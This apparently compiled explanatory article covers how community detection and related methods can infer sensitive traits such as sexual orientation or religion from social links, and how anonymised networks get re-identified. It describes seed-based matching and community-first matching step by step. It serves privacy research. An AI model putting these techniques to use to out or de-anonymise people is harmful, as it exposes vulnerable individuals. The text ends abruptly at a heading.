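# Privacy and Dignity Risks of Inferring Sensitive Group Membership from Social Networks

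## How networks are divided into communities, and why the divisions can reveal private facts

An algorithm receives a social network as a list of users and a list of links between them, such as friendships on a platform, follows, emails or phone calls. Community detection uses only the links to find communities, which are sets of users who have more connections to one another than to the rest of the network. Sociologists worked on the problem in the 1980s and physicists took it up around 2002, according to *20 years of network community detection* (Fortunato and Newman, 2022).

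People don't pick their connections at random. Members of a congregation know one another, and so do party activists. Dividing a network into communities can therefore group users by a fact that some of them have kept private, such as their religion or politics. Liu, Do, Usunier and colleagues warn in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (2023) that this division can breach privacy, and that guessing people's hidden characteristics from indirect evidence raises concerns of dignity, especially for vulnerable groups such as queer or religious communities.

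### Finding communities from links alone

There are enormously many ways to divide even a small network, so an algorithm needs a score to compare them. The most popular score is modularity, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced. It is the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share that would fall inside them if everyone kept the same number of links but the links landed at random. In symbols,

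Q = Σ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²),

where eᵢᵢ is the share of all links that have both ends in community i, and aᵢ is the share of link ends that belong to community i (every link has two ends).

In a network of six users who form two triangles joined by a single link, 6 of the 7 links are internal if each triangle counts as a community. Each triangle holds 7 of the 14 link ends, so if the links were placed at random, on average a quarter would fall inside the first triangle and a quarter inside the second. Modularity is the share of links that are internal minus the share expected by chance, which here is 6/7 − 1/2, or 0.36. Putting all six users in one community makes every link internal, but random links would all be internal too, so the score is zero. Moving one of the two bridging users into the other triangle's community gives 0.12. Newman and Girvan found that networks with real community structure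 typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

Finding the division with the highest possible score is computationally intractable for large networks, so people use shortcuts. The best known is the Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, proposed. It works like this:

1. Put every user in a community of one.
2. Take the users in turn. For each, calculate how much modularity would rise if that user joined the community of each neighbour, and make the best move if it raises the score at all. Keep going round until no single move helps.
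3. Shrink each community to a single point, and give the link between two points a weight equal to the total weight of the links between the two communities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller network until nothing changes.

On the six-user network, the method stops at the two triangles because merging them would return the score to zero. It is also very fast, and in 2008 it divided a network of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. In the retrospective *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later*, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) counted just over 20,000 citations and listed versions of the method in many standard software packages. Anyone with a list of links who can run one of those packages can produce a division.

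A stochastic block model treats a group as a cause of links, whereas modularity treats it only as a region where links are dense. The model assumes that every user belongs to a hidden group, and that the chance of a link between two users depends only on their groups. The analyst infers the hidden groups that would best explain the observed links. In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues used groups of 100, with a 20% chance of a link between two members of the same group and a 5% chance otherwise. A user in that network has about 20 links inside the group and about five to each of the other groups.

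Newman and Girvan noted that their algorithms always produce some division, even of a random network, and modularity methods in general share this weakness. Peixoto (2021) argues that people should generally avoid using descriptive methods, which only summarise the pattern of links, to draw conclusions about what produced it. This is a problem for privacy because a cluster may arise by chance, and someone may still use it to guess at its members' lives.

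Small groups are harder to find than large ones. Maximizing modularity tends to merge communities smaller than roughly the square root of the number of links into bigger ones. Louvain reduces this problem a little, because its early passes keep finer divisions that the later passes merge. Block models have a related difficulty, which Li and Peel (2026), in *Detectability of minority communities in networks*, worked out for spectral clustering, a technique that identifies groups from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links. Roughly, a community is detectable only if its size multiplied by the difference between the two link probabilities exceeds the square root of the average number of links per user.

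Suppose a network has fifteen groups of 100 and two groups of 50, with the same 20% and 5% chances as before. Users have about 95 links each. A large group scores (100 × 0.15)² = 225, well above the threshold of 95. A small one scores (50 × 0.15)² = 56, so the method can't tell the two small groups from each other. The score for telling them apart from the large groups is about 63, which is also too low, so the method merges the small groups into the large ones. A sexual or religious minority might escape a crude partition for this reason alone, but that protection would be accidental. Li and Peel found that a different algorithm, belief propagation, detects minority communities markedly better. Their results come from theory and synthetic networks, so they don't establish how often real minorities go undetected.

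### Why a community says something about its members

Homophily is the tendency of people who share a characteristic to be connected more often than chance predicts. Drawing on earlier sociology, Liu and colleagues list race and ethnicity, age, religion, education, occupation and gender, roughly in that order, among the strongest sources of homophily in people's personal surroundings. Sexual orientation is not on their list, so whether friendships reveal it has to be tested by trying to infer it, as the experiments in the next section do.

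Because of homophily, an algorithm can sort people by traits such as religion using only the links between them, without looking at their profiles. If Catholics in some town mostly befriend other Catholics, the links among them are dense, and a method that looks for dense regions will tend to group them together.

In an unusually clear case from 2008, Blondel and colleagues ran Louvain on six months of calls between 2.6 million Belgian phone customers. The algorithm used only who called whom and how often. They then compared the communities it found with the language each customer had declared to the operator. In all but one of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 people, over 85% of members shared a language. Someone who knew only a customer's community could usually have guessed whether the customer spoke French or Dutch. A person's language is rarely a secret in Belgium, but Blondel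 and colleagues pointed out that the same approach could reveal the "religious or ethnic homogeneity of communities". They saw this as a way to study a country's social cohesion.

The smaller languages in the same data showed less consistent patterns. More than 60% of German speakers fell into a single community, while English speakers were spread fairly evenly across all of them. To guess whether a given member of that community speaks German, an observer would need to know what share of the community speaks it. That share could be less than half even though most German speakers belong to the community.

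The match with language does not by itself show that people choose whom to call by language. *Uncovering space-independent communities in spatial networks*, a 2010 paper, analyzed Belgian calls grouped by commune, the local administrative unit. Ordinary modularity produced 18 spatially compact clusters, which the paper attributes mainly to calls between nearby places. French and Dutch speakers largely live in different parts of Belgium, so distance could account for some of the sorting by language. This is a serious problem for a sociologist who wants to know why the groups exist, but much less of one for someone who only wants to guess a person's language, because the guess works just as well whether the cause is affinity or geography.

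Homophily also varies widely between networks and between attributes. Liu and colleagues measure it with assortativity, which is zero when links ignore an attribute and one when links join only people who share it. Assortativity was 0.81 for party among 1,222 American political blogs, and 0.90 for country among Asian users of the music service Last.fm. It was only 0.02 for gender among European users of Deezer, another music service, and communities in that network were close to useless for inferring gender. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's sparseness, since people make very few connections on Deezer and mostly go there to listen to music. A list of links is therefore dangerous only for some attributes on some platforms, and it's hard to tell which without checking.

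### How an unnamed cluster gets a name

The algorithm assigns each user a cluster number. Users 212 and 4,031, for example, might both be in cluster 17. The output doesn't include labels such as "queer", "Muslim" or "conservative". Someone can link a cluster to one of these attributes only by comparing it with users whose attribute is already known, perhaps because they state it on their profiles.

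Suppose a cluster has 200 members, and 30 of them mention a religion. If 27 of those 30 belong to the same small church, an observer may well label the cluster with that church's name and infer that the 170 members who said nothing probably belong to it too. A person, or a program that a person set up for the purpose, assigns this label after the algorithm has grouped the members. The inference is less reliable than 27 out of 30 suggests. People who are open about belonging to a minority may have different social ties from those who are not, in which case the 90% rate would not apply to the other 170. The cluster may also have formed around something else, such as a school that many of the church's members attended.

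In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) warn against grading a community detection algorithm by whether it recovers a known attribute of the users, as researchers often do. A mismatch could have several explanations. The algorithm may have performed badly, the network may have no detectable communities, the attribute may be unrelated to the links, or the communities may reflect a different aspect of the network. They also prove that a network's links never uniquely determine its communities, because different hidden groupings can produce exactly the same links.

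Their main illustration is a karate club at an American university, which the anthropologist Wayne Zachary observed in the early 1970s. The club had 34 members and split in two after a dispute. Newman and Girvan's preferred algorithm, working from friendships before the split, placed all but one member in the faction they later joined. But when Peel and colleagues fitted a basic stochastic block model to the same club, the best division separated leaders from followers and corresponded poorly to the factions. A variant that accounts for some members having many more links than others produced a division close to the factions. Both divisions are reasonable descriptions of the club, but an observer who used the leader-follower division to infer which side each member was on would have got many of them wrong.

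Labeling a cluster can harm someone in it, either by revealing something they had kept private or by describing them falsely.

### Learning a fact and learning a name

Liu and colleagues mention two kinds of privacy breach that can follow from community detection. The two differ in what the observer knows at the start.

In attribute disclosure, the observer already knows who the person is and learns a hidden fact about them. Suppose Maria has an account under her own name and says nothing about her sexual orientation. A colleague notices that her community contains many openly lesbian users and concludes that Maria is a lesbian too. If the colleague is right, telling others would be outing, which means revealing someone's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent.

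In re-identification, which many papers call de-anonymisation, the observer starts instead with a record without a name and finds out whose it is. In the Belgian phone data, each customer had an arbitrary key, with age, sex, language and postcode attached. Suppose someone compared the pattern of calls around one key with a public list of friendships and worked out that the key was Maria's. They would then have everything recorded under it, including whom she calls.

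Either breach can make the other easier. A re-identified record may contain a sensitive attribute, and a correctly guessed attribute narrows the search for the owner of an anonymous record. The defences differ, though. Removing names offers some protection against re-identification but doesn't help a user like Maria in the first case, whose name was public from the start.

### Three ways of describing membership

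The discussion so far has assumed a partition, which puts every user in exactly one community. Blondel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that partitions are the most popular form of community division, and that their results are easier to interpret than those of overlapping methods. That ease is part of the risk, because a partition gives an observer a list of people who can all be given the same label.

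Overlapping membership lets a user belong to several communities, fully or partly. Maria might belong 60% to a community around her workplace and 40% to one around a lesbian choir. This is closer to how people live, but someone could still identify the choir community and Maria's link to it.

A similarity kernel is a table of weights that records how close each pair of users is in the network, without dividing the users into groups. It might show that Maria is very close to one woman in the choir and rather far from her own manager. Liu and colleagues built their fairness measure on such a table to avoid assigning anyone to a group. A partition is the special case in which every pair inside a community counts as completely similar and every other pair as completely dissimilar.

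Even if the table omits the groups, someone may still be able to recover them. Liu and colleagues computed their weights from an embedding, which gives each user a list of numbers that is similar for closely connected users. They note that an analyst can also use such embeddings to recover the hidden groups of a stochastic block model.

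## Experiments that infer hidden attributes from communities

To label a cluster, an observer has to compare it with users whose attribute they already know. Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010), in *You Are Who You Know*, tested how many such users are needed. They asked whether the attributes some Facebook users disclose, combined with friendship lists, are enough to infer the same attributes for everyone else.

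### Growing a community around a few known members

In May 2008 the researchers logged in to the Facebook account of a team member who was a student at Rice University in Houston, and ran a program that followed friendship links outward for nine hours. Facebook at the time let members of a university network see one another's friends by default, so the program reached 6,156 students and alumni. It collected only names and lists of friends. The researchers took the attributes from the university's online directories, which gave each student's year of entry, subject and residential college (a dormitory with its own cafeteria and social life). They ended up with 1,220 undergraduates joined by 43,208 links, and 501 graduate students joined by 3,255. They also downloaded 63,731 profiles from Facebook's New Orleans network, which anyone could join.

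They first measured how strongly friends tend to share each attribute. Their measure, affinity, is the share of links that join two people with the same value of an attribute, divided by the share expected by chance. In New Orleans, affinity was 53.2 for high school, 2.87 for hometown and 1.86 for political views. Among Rice undergraduates, it was 4.49 for residential college, 2.33 for major and 1.97 for year of entry.

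A high affinity doesn't guarantee that people who share an attribute form a community. Major has a higher affinity than year, but its modularity is only 0.055, compared with 0.259 for year. Together, these measures imply that about a tenth of undergraduate friendships are between people with the same major and about half are between people of the same year. Rice had 52 majors in the data, so a tenth is well above chance but still too little to make a dense cluster.

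To find the rest of a group, the algorithm starts with the labelled users as its community and adds one user at a time. At each step it picks whichever user most increases a score called normalised conductance, and it stops when no addition would increase the score. In simplified form,

C = I / (I + X) − (I + X) / (I + O + 2X),

where I is the number of links inside the community, X the number that cross its boundary and O the number that lie wholly outside. The first fraction is the share of the community's links that stay inside it, and the second, as with modularity, is the share that chance would produce.

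The six users from the previous section form two triangles joined by a single link. If an observer knows only the two members of one triangle who are not on that link, those two score zero. Adding the third member of their triangle raises the score to 0.25, and adding the user at the other end of the link would return it to zero, so the algorithm stops at the triangle. Mislove and colleagues also tried three older algorithms that, unlike this one, do not adjust for chance, and these often kept adding users until they had included much or all of the network.

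The method worked very well for residential colleges. Given 20% of a college's members, it found over 80% of the rest, and over 95% of the students it returned lived there. An average college had about 136 undergraduates in the data, so someone who knew where 27 of them lived could find at least 87 of the other 109 and would wrongly include only four or five outsiders. The method also worked well for year of entry once it had 20% to 30% of the members, and for graduate students' departments. For major, however, every algorithm had extremely low precision, meaning that very few of the students it returned shared the major.

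The researchers also tried to sort all users at once. They put the labelled users into clusters in advance and let a standard community detection algorithm place the others. With 20% of undergraduates labelled by college or year, they report over 80% accuracy for the rest. They base this figure on normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for two unrelated divisions to 1 for two identical ones, so it isn't the share of students placed correctly.

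### From dormitories to politics

A student's residential college is about as easy to infer from friendships as an attribute can be. Rice assigns new undergraduates to its nine colleges at random, and they eat, live and socialise there until they graduate, so the college produces the friendships. Students are not assigned housing by religion or sexual orientation, so the result for colleges shows what is possible when an attribute organises people's daily lives. Most of the attributes in the study are also harmless, and the researchers could look many of them up in a directory.

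The New Orleans network is closer to an ordinary platform, and the results there were much weaker. Mislove and colleagues looked at all 7,203 groups of at least 15 users who had listed the same thing on their profiles. Only 92 had a normalised conductance above 0.2. Many of the others were groups nobody would expect to cluster, such as people with the same birthday or favourite film. For the 92, an observer who knew a quarter of a group's members could find about 75% of the rest, with a precision of about 35%.

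That precision is probably an underestimate, because the researchers counted a user as an error if the user's profile left the attribute out, even if the user had gone to the high school in question. But the researchers picked the 92 groups using everything their members had disclosed. An observer with data on only a quarter of the members would find it harder to tell which groups were worth trying.

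Political views are the most sensitive attribute for which Mislove and colleagues report an affinity. The figure is 1.86, compared with 53.2 for high school, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. If a town splits evenly between two parties, half of all links would join people of the same party by chance, so affinity cannot exceed 2. With a hundred high schools of equal size, it could reach 100. The researchers don't give the sizes of the political groups, so it's hard to say how much friendship in New Orleans followed politics. They also published no separate test of whether their method could recover political views.

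### Friends against declared groups

*To join or not to join* (Zheleva and Getoor, 2009) did test political views, along with several other attributes. It compared friendship links with declared groups, which users join openly, such as a photography club on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Declared groups have names, unlike detected communities, which are only numbered. For most of the results below, the researchers hid the attribute for about half of the users, chosen at random, and tried to recover it from the rest.

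On Flickr, the hidden attribute was the user's country. The sample had 9,179 users from 55 countries, and guessing the most common country for everyone was right 27.7% of the time. Guessing the most common country among each user's friends was hardly better, at 28.4%, because the guess was mostly the United States. Only 23.5% of links joined people from the same country. An attack based on a stochastic block model, which compared each user's links with the typical pattern for each country, was right only 8.8% of the time, even though the researchers gave it every other user's country.

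Friendships did help once the researchers used them differently. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to treat every possible friend as a separate clue. For example, it could learn that people linked to a particular account tend to be Italian, even if most of their friends are American. The classifier was right 56.5% of the time.

Using declared groups raised accuracy further, to 63.5%. Groups whose visible members mostly shared a country gave the best results. They covered about half of the hidden users, and the classifier was right for 83.6% of that half. One user claimed to be from all over the world but belonged to a group called "::PONX::", the title of a Mexican magazine, so Zheleva and Getoor concluded that this person was most likely from Mexico. The attack no longer worked when they simulated hidden users who stayed out of such revealing groups.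 At the time, though, neither Flickr nor Facebook let people hide their membership of a public group.

For the Facebook profiles of first-year students at a small college, the classifier got gender right 68.6% of the time from friends and 73.4% from shared tastes in books, music and films, which stood in for groups, against a baseline of 50%. For political views, guessing the most common view was right 56.5% of the time. Friendship links raised this only to 58.1%, which was within the noise, and shared tastes lowered it to 45.2%. The political result covers 965 students at one college, and favourite films are a poor substitute for membership of a political group. The friendship result contrasts with the American political blogs in the previous section, which link overwhelmingly to blogs on their own side. Bloggers choose their links partly for political reasons, while first-year students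 may add each other on Facebook for other reasons.

### Sexual orientation from friends

In a class project called "Gaydar", Massachusetts Institute of Technology students Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree tried to infer men's sexual orientation, which can be dangerous to reveal, from their Facebook friends. According to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009), they began with men in the MIT network who stated their orientation, of whom 1,544 said they were straight, 21 bisexual and 33 gay. Gay men had a larger share of gay friends than straight men did, between 3 and 18.3 times as large according to Marcus (2009) in *'Too much information'*. The students then ran their program on 947 men who had not stated their orientation.

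Of those 947, the students personally knew ten to be gay, and the program labelled all ten correctly. It did less well for lesbian women and bisexual people of either sex. The ten cases suggest that the program was good at recognising gay men, but they do not show how often it would call a straight man gay. About 2% of the men who stated an orientation said they were gay. If the same were true of the men who stated none, an error rate of 5% among the straight men would produce more than two false labels for every correct one. Fellow students also already knew that the ten were gay, so these men may not be typical of those who had told nobody.

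*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) tested the idea on a much larger scale. The researchers used public profiles that the Internet Archive had saved from Friendster, an early social network, before the site dropped its social features. Just over a million users had stated their gender and whether they were interested in dating men, women or both, and the researchers sorted them into six classes by these answers. For each user, they counted the orientations, genders, ages and relationship statuses of friends, friends of friends and people one step further out. They then hid the answers of a random share of users and trained a classifier on the rest.

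Sarigol and colleagues studied how much privacy users who don't disclose their sexual orientation lose when others disclose theirs. They scored the predictions with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when predictions are no better than chance and 1 when they are perfect, and calculated how fast it rose as more users disclosed their orientation. They call this rate the privacy leak factor. A factor of 0.24 means that going from no disclosure to full disclosure would raise kappa by about 0.24.

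They then repeated the exercise for people without accounts. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could treat the early members as the whole network and everyone who joined later as outsiders. They assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members had uploaded their contact lists, which would show the platform who knew each outsider. Here the leak factor is the rate at which predictions about outsiders improved as the network grew.

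| Class | Share of sample | Leak factor, users who hide their orientation | Leak factor, non-users (90% of members share contacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight men | 47% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Straight women | 23% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Lesbian women | 2% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The paper only partly supports the claim that small groups run a higher risk. Among users, gay men had a leak factor twelve times that of straight men, but among non-users it was about half that of straight men. The leak factor measures how quickly predictions improve, so a class that was already easy to predict can have a low value. Lesbian women were the smallest class, and the classifier found only 2% to 4% of them, though it was right up to 60% of the time when it labeled a user as a lesbian.

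In one simulation, where 60% of people had joined the network and 90% of members shared their contacts, the classifier correctly classified 52% of the non-users who had at least one friend on it. Nearly half the sample were straight men, so labelling everyone a straight man would have done almost as well. Predictions improved for people whose friends were well connected.

The experiment has two weaknesses that are hard to avoid. Its "non-users" joined Friendster later, and they may differ from people who never would. The researchers also chose at random whose orientation to hide. Gay men who actually hide theirs may have fewer openly gay friends, which would make the classifier less accurate for the men it could harm most.

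### Contact lists, posts and lists made by other people

Recent studies use language models, which can draw on much more than links. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Radway, Robert and colleagues built an app called Priva-See and asked 465 people in the United States to install it. The app collected their contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten photos. Language models then made guesses about each person, and a further step picked the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. Participants rated 48.8% of these guesses as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. They rated 53.9% as accurate when the model's stated reasoning mentioned contacts.

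The models were given each contact's name, area code and any organisation the phone's owner had entered. In one case the organisation names included a term common in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and the model inferred that the owner was probably a member. This is much like labelling a cluster by its openly religious members, except that the model had no information about which contacts knew one another and ran no community detection. Religion accounted for 4.5% of the inferences and sexual orientation for 1.4%, so the overall accuracy mostly reflects other subjects, such as location and finances. The experiment used open models from 2024 running on eight graphics processors, and Radway and colleagues expect that a large company could do considerably better.

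Language models can also infer a lot about people from their own writing. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that reads someone's posts and guesses attributes such as age, income and occupation. It was right 86.7% of the time on a test covering eight attributes. The system builds a graph of concepts from one user's posts and needs no friendship links. An observer may hardly need the network of someone who writes a lot, though the network remains useful for guessing about people who post nothing.

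Methods that use links have also advanced. A graph neural network makes predictions about a user by combining the user's own data with data from the people they are linked to. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) covers two attacks that guess a user's hidden label. One takes a majority vote among the labels of the user's neighbours, much as Zheleva and Getoor did. The other adds a fake user, links it to the target and works out the target's label from the model's predictions. This attack doesn't require knowing anyone else's label.

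On the social network Bluesky, users may label other people by putting them in starter packs. A starter pack is a list of 8 to 150 accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once, and people often build one around a profession, a place or an identity. *Finding Common Ground* (Kumar, Swaminathan Xavier Prince and colleagues, 2026) studied 365,842 packs covering about two million accounts. Whoever creates a pack decides who is in it. The people on the list can't add or remove themselves, and may not know they are listed.

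Kumar and colleagues compared the vocabulary of pairs of users, without trying to infer anyone's attributes. They found that the vocabulary of two people who shared one pack was about twice as similar as that of comparable pairs who shared none. Similarity rose with the number of shared packs. Closeness in the network of follows didn't fully explain the effect, so the packs carry some information about people that the follows don't. The researchers warn that packs may reveal affiliations that users "did not themselves disclose".

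A pack usually has a title, so an observer doesn't need to find a cluster and match it with labelled users. If someone puts Maria in a pack called "Lesbian writers", everyone who opens it can see her listed as one. The label may be false. The creator might have added her because she reviews lesbian writers' books.

### What a label says about one person

Suppose 500 of a platform's 10,000 users belong to a minority, and an algorithm finds a community of 400 users that includes 240 of them. A user picked at random from the platform has a 5% chance of belonging to the minority, while a user picked at random from the community has a 60% chance. This twelvefold increase is a serious loss of privacy for anyone who wanted to hide that they belong to the minority.

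Community membership is still a poor basis for labelling people. An observer who labels the whole community is wrong about 160 of its members, who may suffer for something that isn't true of them, and misses 260 members of the minority who are in other communities. Overall accuracy obscures most of these errors. Labelling the community is right for 95.8% of users despite the 420 mistakes, but labelling nobody would be right for 95%.

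The 60% also overstates how likely people who have said nothing are to belong to the minority. Suppose 120 of the 240 are already open about belonging, and none of the other 160 community members have said that they don't belong. Excluding the 120 whose membership is already known leaves 280 people, of whom 120, or 43%, belong to the minority.

Rarer attributes are harder to infer. In the example, 48% of the minority are in the community, compared with 1.7% of everyone else. If the minority had only 100 members and those rates stayed the same, the community would contain 48 of them and about 167 other people. A member of the community would then have a 22% chance of belonging to the minority.

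A single figure for a whole community also hides differences between its members. Perhaps 200 of the 400 have nearly all their friends inside it, and 90% of these belong to the minority. The other 200 are on its edge, with friends in many communities, and only 30% of them belong to the minority. The average is still 60%, which is well below the rate for the first 200 and twice the rate for the others.

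Methods that rely on homophily also tend to mislabel people who are in the minority within their own circle. In Sarigol and colleagues' simulation of non-users, gay men commonly had about one gay friend in ten, and the classifier identified only 9% of these men. It did clearly better when two to five in ten of a man's friends were gay. A gay man whose friends are nearly all straight is therefore fairly safe from this kind of outing, while a straight man with many gay friends is more likely to be falsely labeled gay.

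### When communities and attributes don't match

The community in the example matches the minority rather well. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, measured how often that happens when an algorithm uses only the links. They ran popular algorithms, including Louvain, on networks whose users or items had recorded attributes, and compared the detected communities with those attributes using a version of normalised mutual information. The match was fairly good on small, common test networks, such as the political blogs. On large networks the score rarely rose above 0.3, even though the researchers kept only each algorithm's best result.

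They also looked at individual groups, in case the overall average had hidden a few good matches. For each recorded group, they found the detected community that overlapped with it most, and scored the match by dividing the number of people in both by the number in either. On the social network Orkut, where users had declared millions of groups, the average score was 0.01 or lower. LiveJournal and Flickr averaged somewhat higher, but no more than 0.19. In general, the results depended more on the network than on the algorithm.

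People can lose a lot of privacy even when the overlap between a community and a minority is low. In the example above, 240 people are in both groups and 660 are in at least one, so the overlap is only 0.36. Yet being in the community raises the probability that someone belongs to the minority from 5% to 60%. A small community made up entirely of people from one large church would have an even lower overlap with the church, but would expose everyone in the community.

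The labelled users also help explain why Mislove and colleagues did so much better at Rice. Hric and colleagues gave their algorithms only links, and these returned whatever divisions scored best. At Rice, residential college and year of entry both form strong communities in the same friendship network, and they cut across each other. An algorithm without labels might find either, or a mixture. Starting with 20% of a college's members steers the algorithm toward that college. For someone trying to infer a sensitive attribute, a modest number of people who are open about it may therefore help more than a better algorithm.

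Peel and colleagues proved that all community detection algorithms are equally accurate when averaged over every possible problem, so one method can outperform another only on particular kinds of network and group. They also developed a statistical test of whether an attribute is related to a network's links. They meant it for scientists, but an observer could use it to check whether an attribute is worth trying to infer before labelling anyone.

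Even a very good match can be wrong about a particular person, as it was for one member of the karate club that Zachary studied. Person number 9 supported the club's president during the dispute, so one would have expected him to follow the president, but he joined the instructor's faction. He was two weeks away from his black belt exam, and going with the president would have meant starting again as a novice.

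## Experiments that re-identify people in anonymised networks

Organisations that share a social network with researchers or advertisers usually replace each name with an arbitrary number but keep the links, because the recipient wants them. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, list many such releases. One covered the sexual relationships of almost 1,000 students at an American high school. If a network like that also lists each person's gender, a single link can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

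The students' privacy then depends on nobody working out who each number stands for. But hardly any two people have the same friends, so a person's links are a clue to their identity. Someone with a second network that names some of the same people can look for places where the links in the two networks match.

### Spreading outward from a few known accounts

Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack begins with seed accounts, which the attacker has already matched between the two networks. In one version, the attacker knows of four people who are all linked to one another, and knows roughly how many links each person has and how many neighbours each pair shares. A program searches the anonymous network for four accounts that fit and accepts them only if no other four fit. The search proved feasible on a copy of the blogging site LiveJournal with 5.3 million users. An attacker could also get seeds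 by joining the network, or by paying a few members for information about themselves and their friends.

The program then works outward from the seeds. Suppose Maria appears under her own name in the second network, and the program has already matched three of her friends there to anonymous accounts. It scores each unmatched anonymous account by dividing the number of those three accounts it links to by the square root of its total number of links. Account 301 has nine links, including all three friends, so it scores 3/√9 = 1. A celebrity's account with 900 links, also including all three, would tie with account 301 without the division, but scores only 3/√900 = 0.1.

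The best candidate also has to stand out from the rest. The program calculates

(best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all the scores

and rejects the match if the result falls below a threshold. It then repeats the comparison in the other direction, to check that Maria is also the best match for account 301. If she is, the pair joins the list and helps the program match Maria's other friends. Early matches contain more errors, so the program returns to them as the list grows.

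The process dies out if it starts with too few seeds. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this on pairs of partly overlapping networks, each with over 100,000 users, cut from one real network. The process became likely to spread somewhere between 15 and 45 seeds. When it failed, it correctly matched a few dozen users at most. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011) compares the process to an epidemic, which also needs enough initial cases to take hold. The threshold depends on the network and on how the attacker picks the seeds.

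In their main test, the researchers tried to re-identify 224,000 Twitter accounts using data from Flickr, which had 3.3 million users. They gave the program 150 seeds and no names. To check its answers, they used about 27,000 pairs of accounts that they had matched separately by username or real name. The program matched 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and left 57% unmatched, so about 72% of its proposed matches were correct. These percentages give more weight to users with more links. The program achieved this even though less than 15% of these users' relationships overlapped between the two sites.

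In 41% of the wrong answers, the program picked an account directly linked to the right one, and in 55% it picked someone who gave the same location. Narayanan and Shmatikov note that an attacker may not need the exact account. If the attacker can narrow Maria down to five accounts, and all five account holders have the same religion, the attacker learns her religion.

The 2011 paper describes using this kind of attack to win a contest run by Kaggle, a company that hosts data science competitions. Entrants had to predict links in an anonymised copy of Flickr's network. The winners collected their own copy of Flickr and matched the contest's accounts to it. Both copies came from the same site, which made the task easier than matching Flickr to Twitter. But the attack showed that deleting names had not been enough to protect a network that somebody had actually released.

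### Matching communities before people

The 2009 method could fail if the attacker had only a few seeds or a poor copy of the links. In 2014, Nilizadeh, Kapadia and Ahn overcame this problem with an approach that Indiana University summarises as "divide-and-conquer". They divide both networks into communities, match the communities, and then match the users. According to *Quantification of De-anonymization Risks in Social Networks* (2017), the community stage finds more seeds, which then improve the matching of the other users.

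Some arithmetic shows why this helps. Suppose a network has 90,000 users with 40 links each, and the attacker has 16 seeds. If the seeds are ordinary users, fewer than one user in a hundred has a seed among their friends. The 2009 method counts friends it has already matched, and nearly all users would have none.

Communities are easier to match than individual users. If the network divides into 300 communities of 300 users, 16 seeds could be enough to match several communities directly, and the links between those communities and the others help match the rest. Community matching is also less affected by noise, meaning links that are missing from one copy or that someone has added to it, perhaps to protect users. Losing a fifth of their links can make two people hard to tell apart, but two communities with a thousand links between them would still have about 800. Once the attacker has matched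 a community correctly, each of its members has 300 candidates instead of 90,000.

Nilizadeh and colleagues tested the method on a real Twitter network of 90,000 users, with 20% noise and 16 seeds. They measured how much anonymity users lost in bits, where losing one bit means that the number of candidates halves. The best earlier technique reduced anonymity by 0 bits, so the attacker learned nothing. Theirs reduced it by 9.71 bits. Halving 90,000 candidates 9.71 times leaves

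90,000 / 2^9.71 ≈ 107.

Not every user ends up with 107 candidates, though. The method matched 40% of users to particular accounts. If 9.71 bits is an average over all users and every match was correct, the matched users would account for about 6.6 of those bits. The other users would still be fairly well hidden, typically among about 2,400 candidates each.

Even people whom an attacker fails to re-identify lose some privacy, because the attacker may know which community they belong to. If the anonymous records include religion, an attacker who has identified Maria's community in the network can guess her religion from the other members' records without finding hers, which is a form of attribute disclosure.

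### When matching can succeed in theory

Onaran, Garg and Erkip (2016), in *Optimal De-Anonymization in Random Graphs with Community Structure*, studied when an attacker can match an anonymous network to a named one. In their model, both are imperfect versions of a single network of real relationships, which has communities. They worked out the attacker's best possible guess and derived sufficient conditions for it to succeed, though it may also succeed when those conditions don't hold.

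In *De-anonymization of Social Networks with Communities*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2017) explain that this result covers networks with two communities, and they extend the analysis to any number. They assume that the real links follow a stochastic block model and that each version of the network keeps a random share of them. They prove that the best guess recovers everyone's identity under conditions they call fairly mild: the network is dense enough, and the ties between communities meet certain requirements.

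Density matters because an attacker can only use links that appear in both versions. If each version keeps half of the real links, someone with 40 friends has on average 10 links in both. If each keeps a tenth, the average falls to 0.4, and about two-thirds of such people have no links in both, which leaves the attacker almost nothing to match them by.

Knowing the communities helps because some links are better evidence than others. Imagine two possible ways of assigning names to accounts. One lines up a link in the first version with a link in the second, and a missing link with a missing link. The other lines up each link with a missing one. If each version keeps half of the real links, and the chance of a real link is p, the model makes the first assignment more probable by a factor of

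4/p − 3.

The factor is 17 for a link inside a community, where the chance of a link is 20%, and 77 for a link between communities, where the chance is 5%. A friendship between two groups that rarely mix therefore helps more to identify someone than a friendship inside either group. An attacker who ignored the communities would give both friendships the same weight.

Finding the best assignment is computationally intractable in general, so Fu and colleagues developed algorithms that approximate it. The algorithms use no seeds, but the attacker must know the communities in at least one of the networks. The researchers tested them on several datasets and correctly re-identified more than 40% of the people even in real networks of scientific co-authors, which fit the model least well. *De-anonymizing Social Networks with Overlapping Community Structure* (2017) extends the approach to people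 who belong to several communities.

### Recognising visitors by the groups they joined

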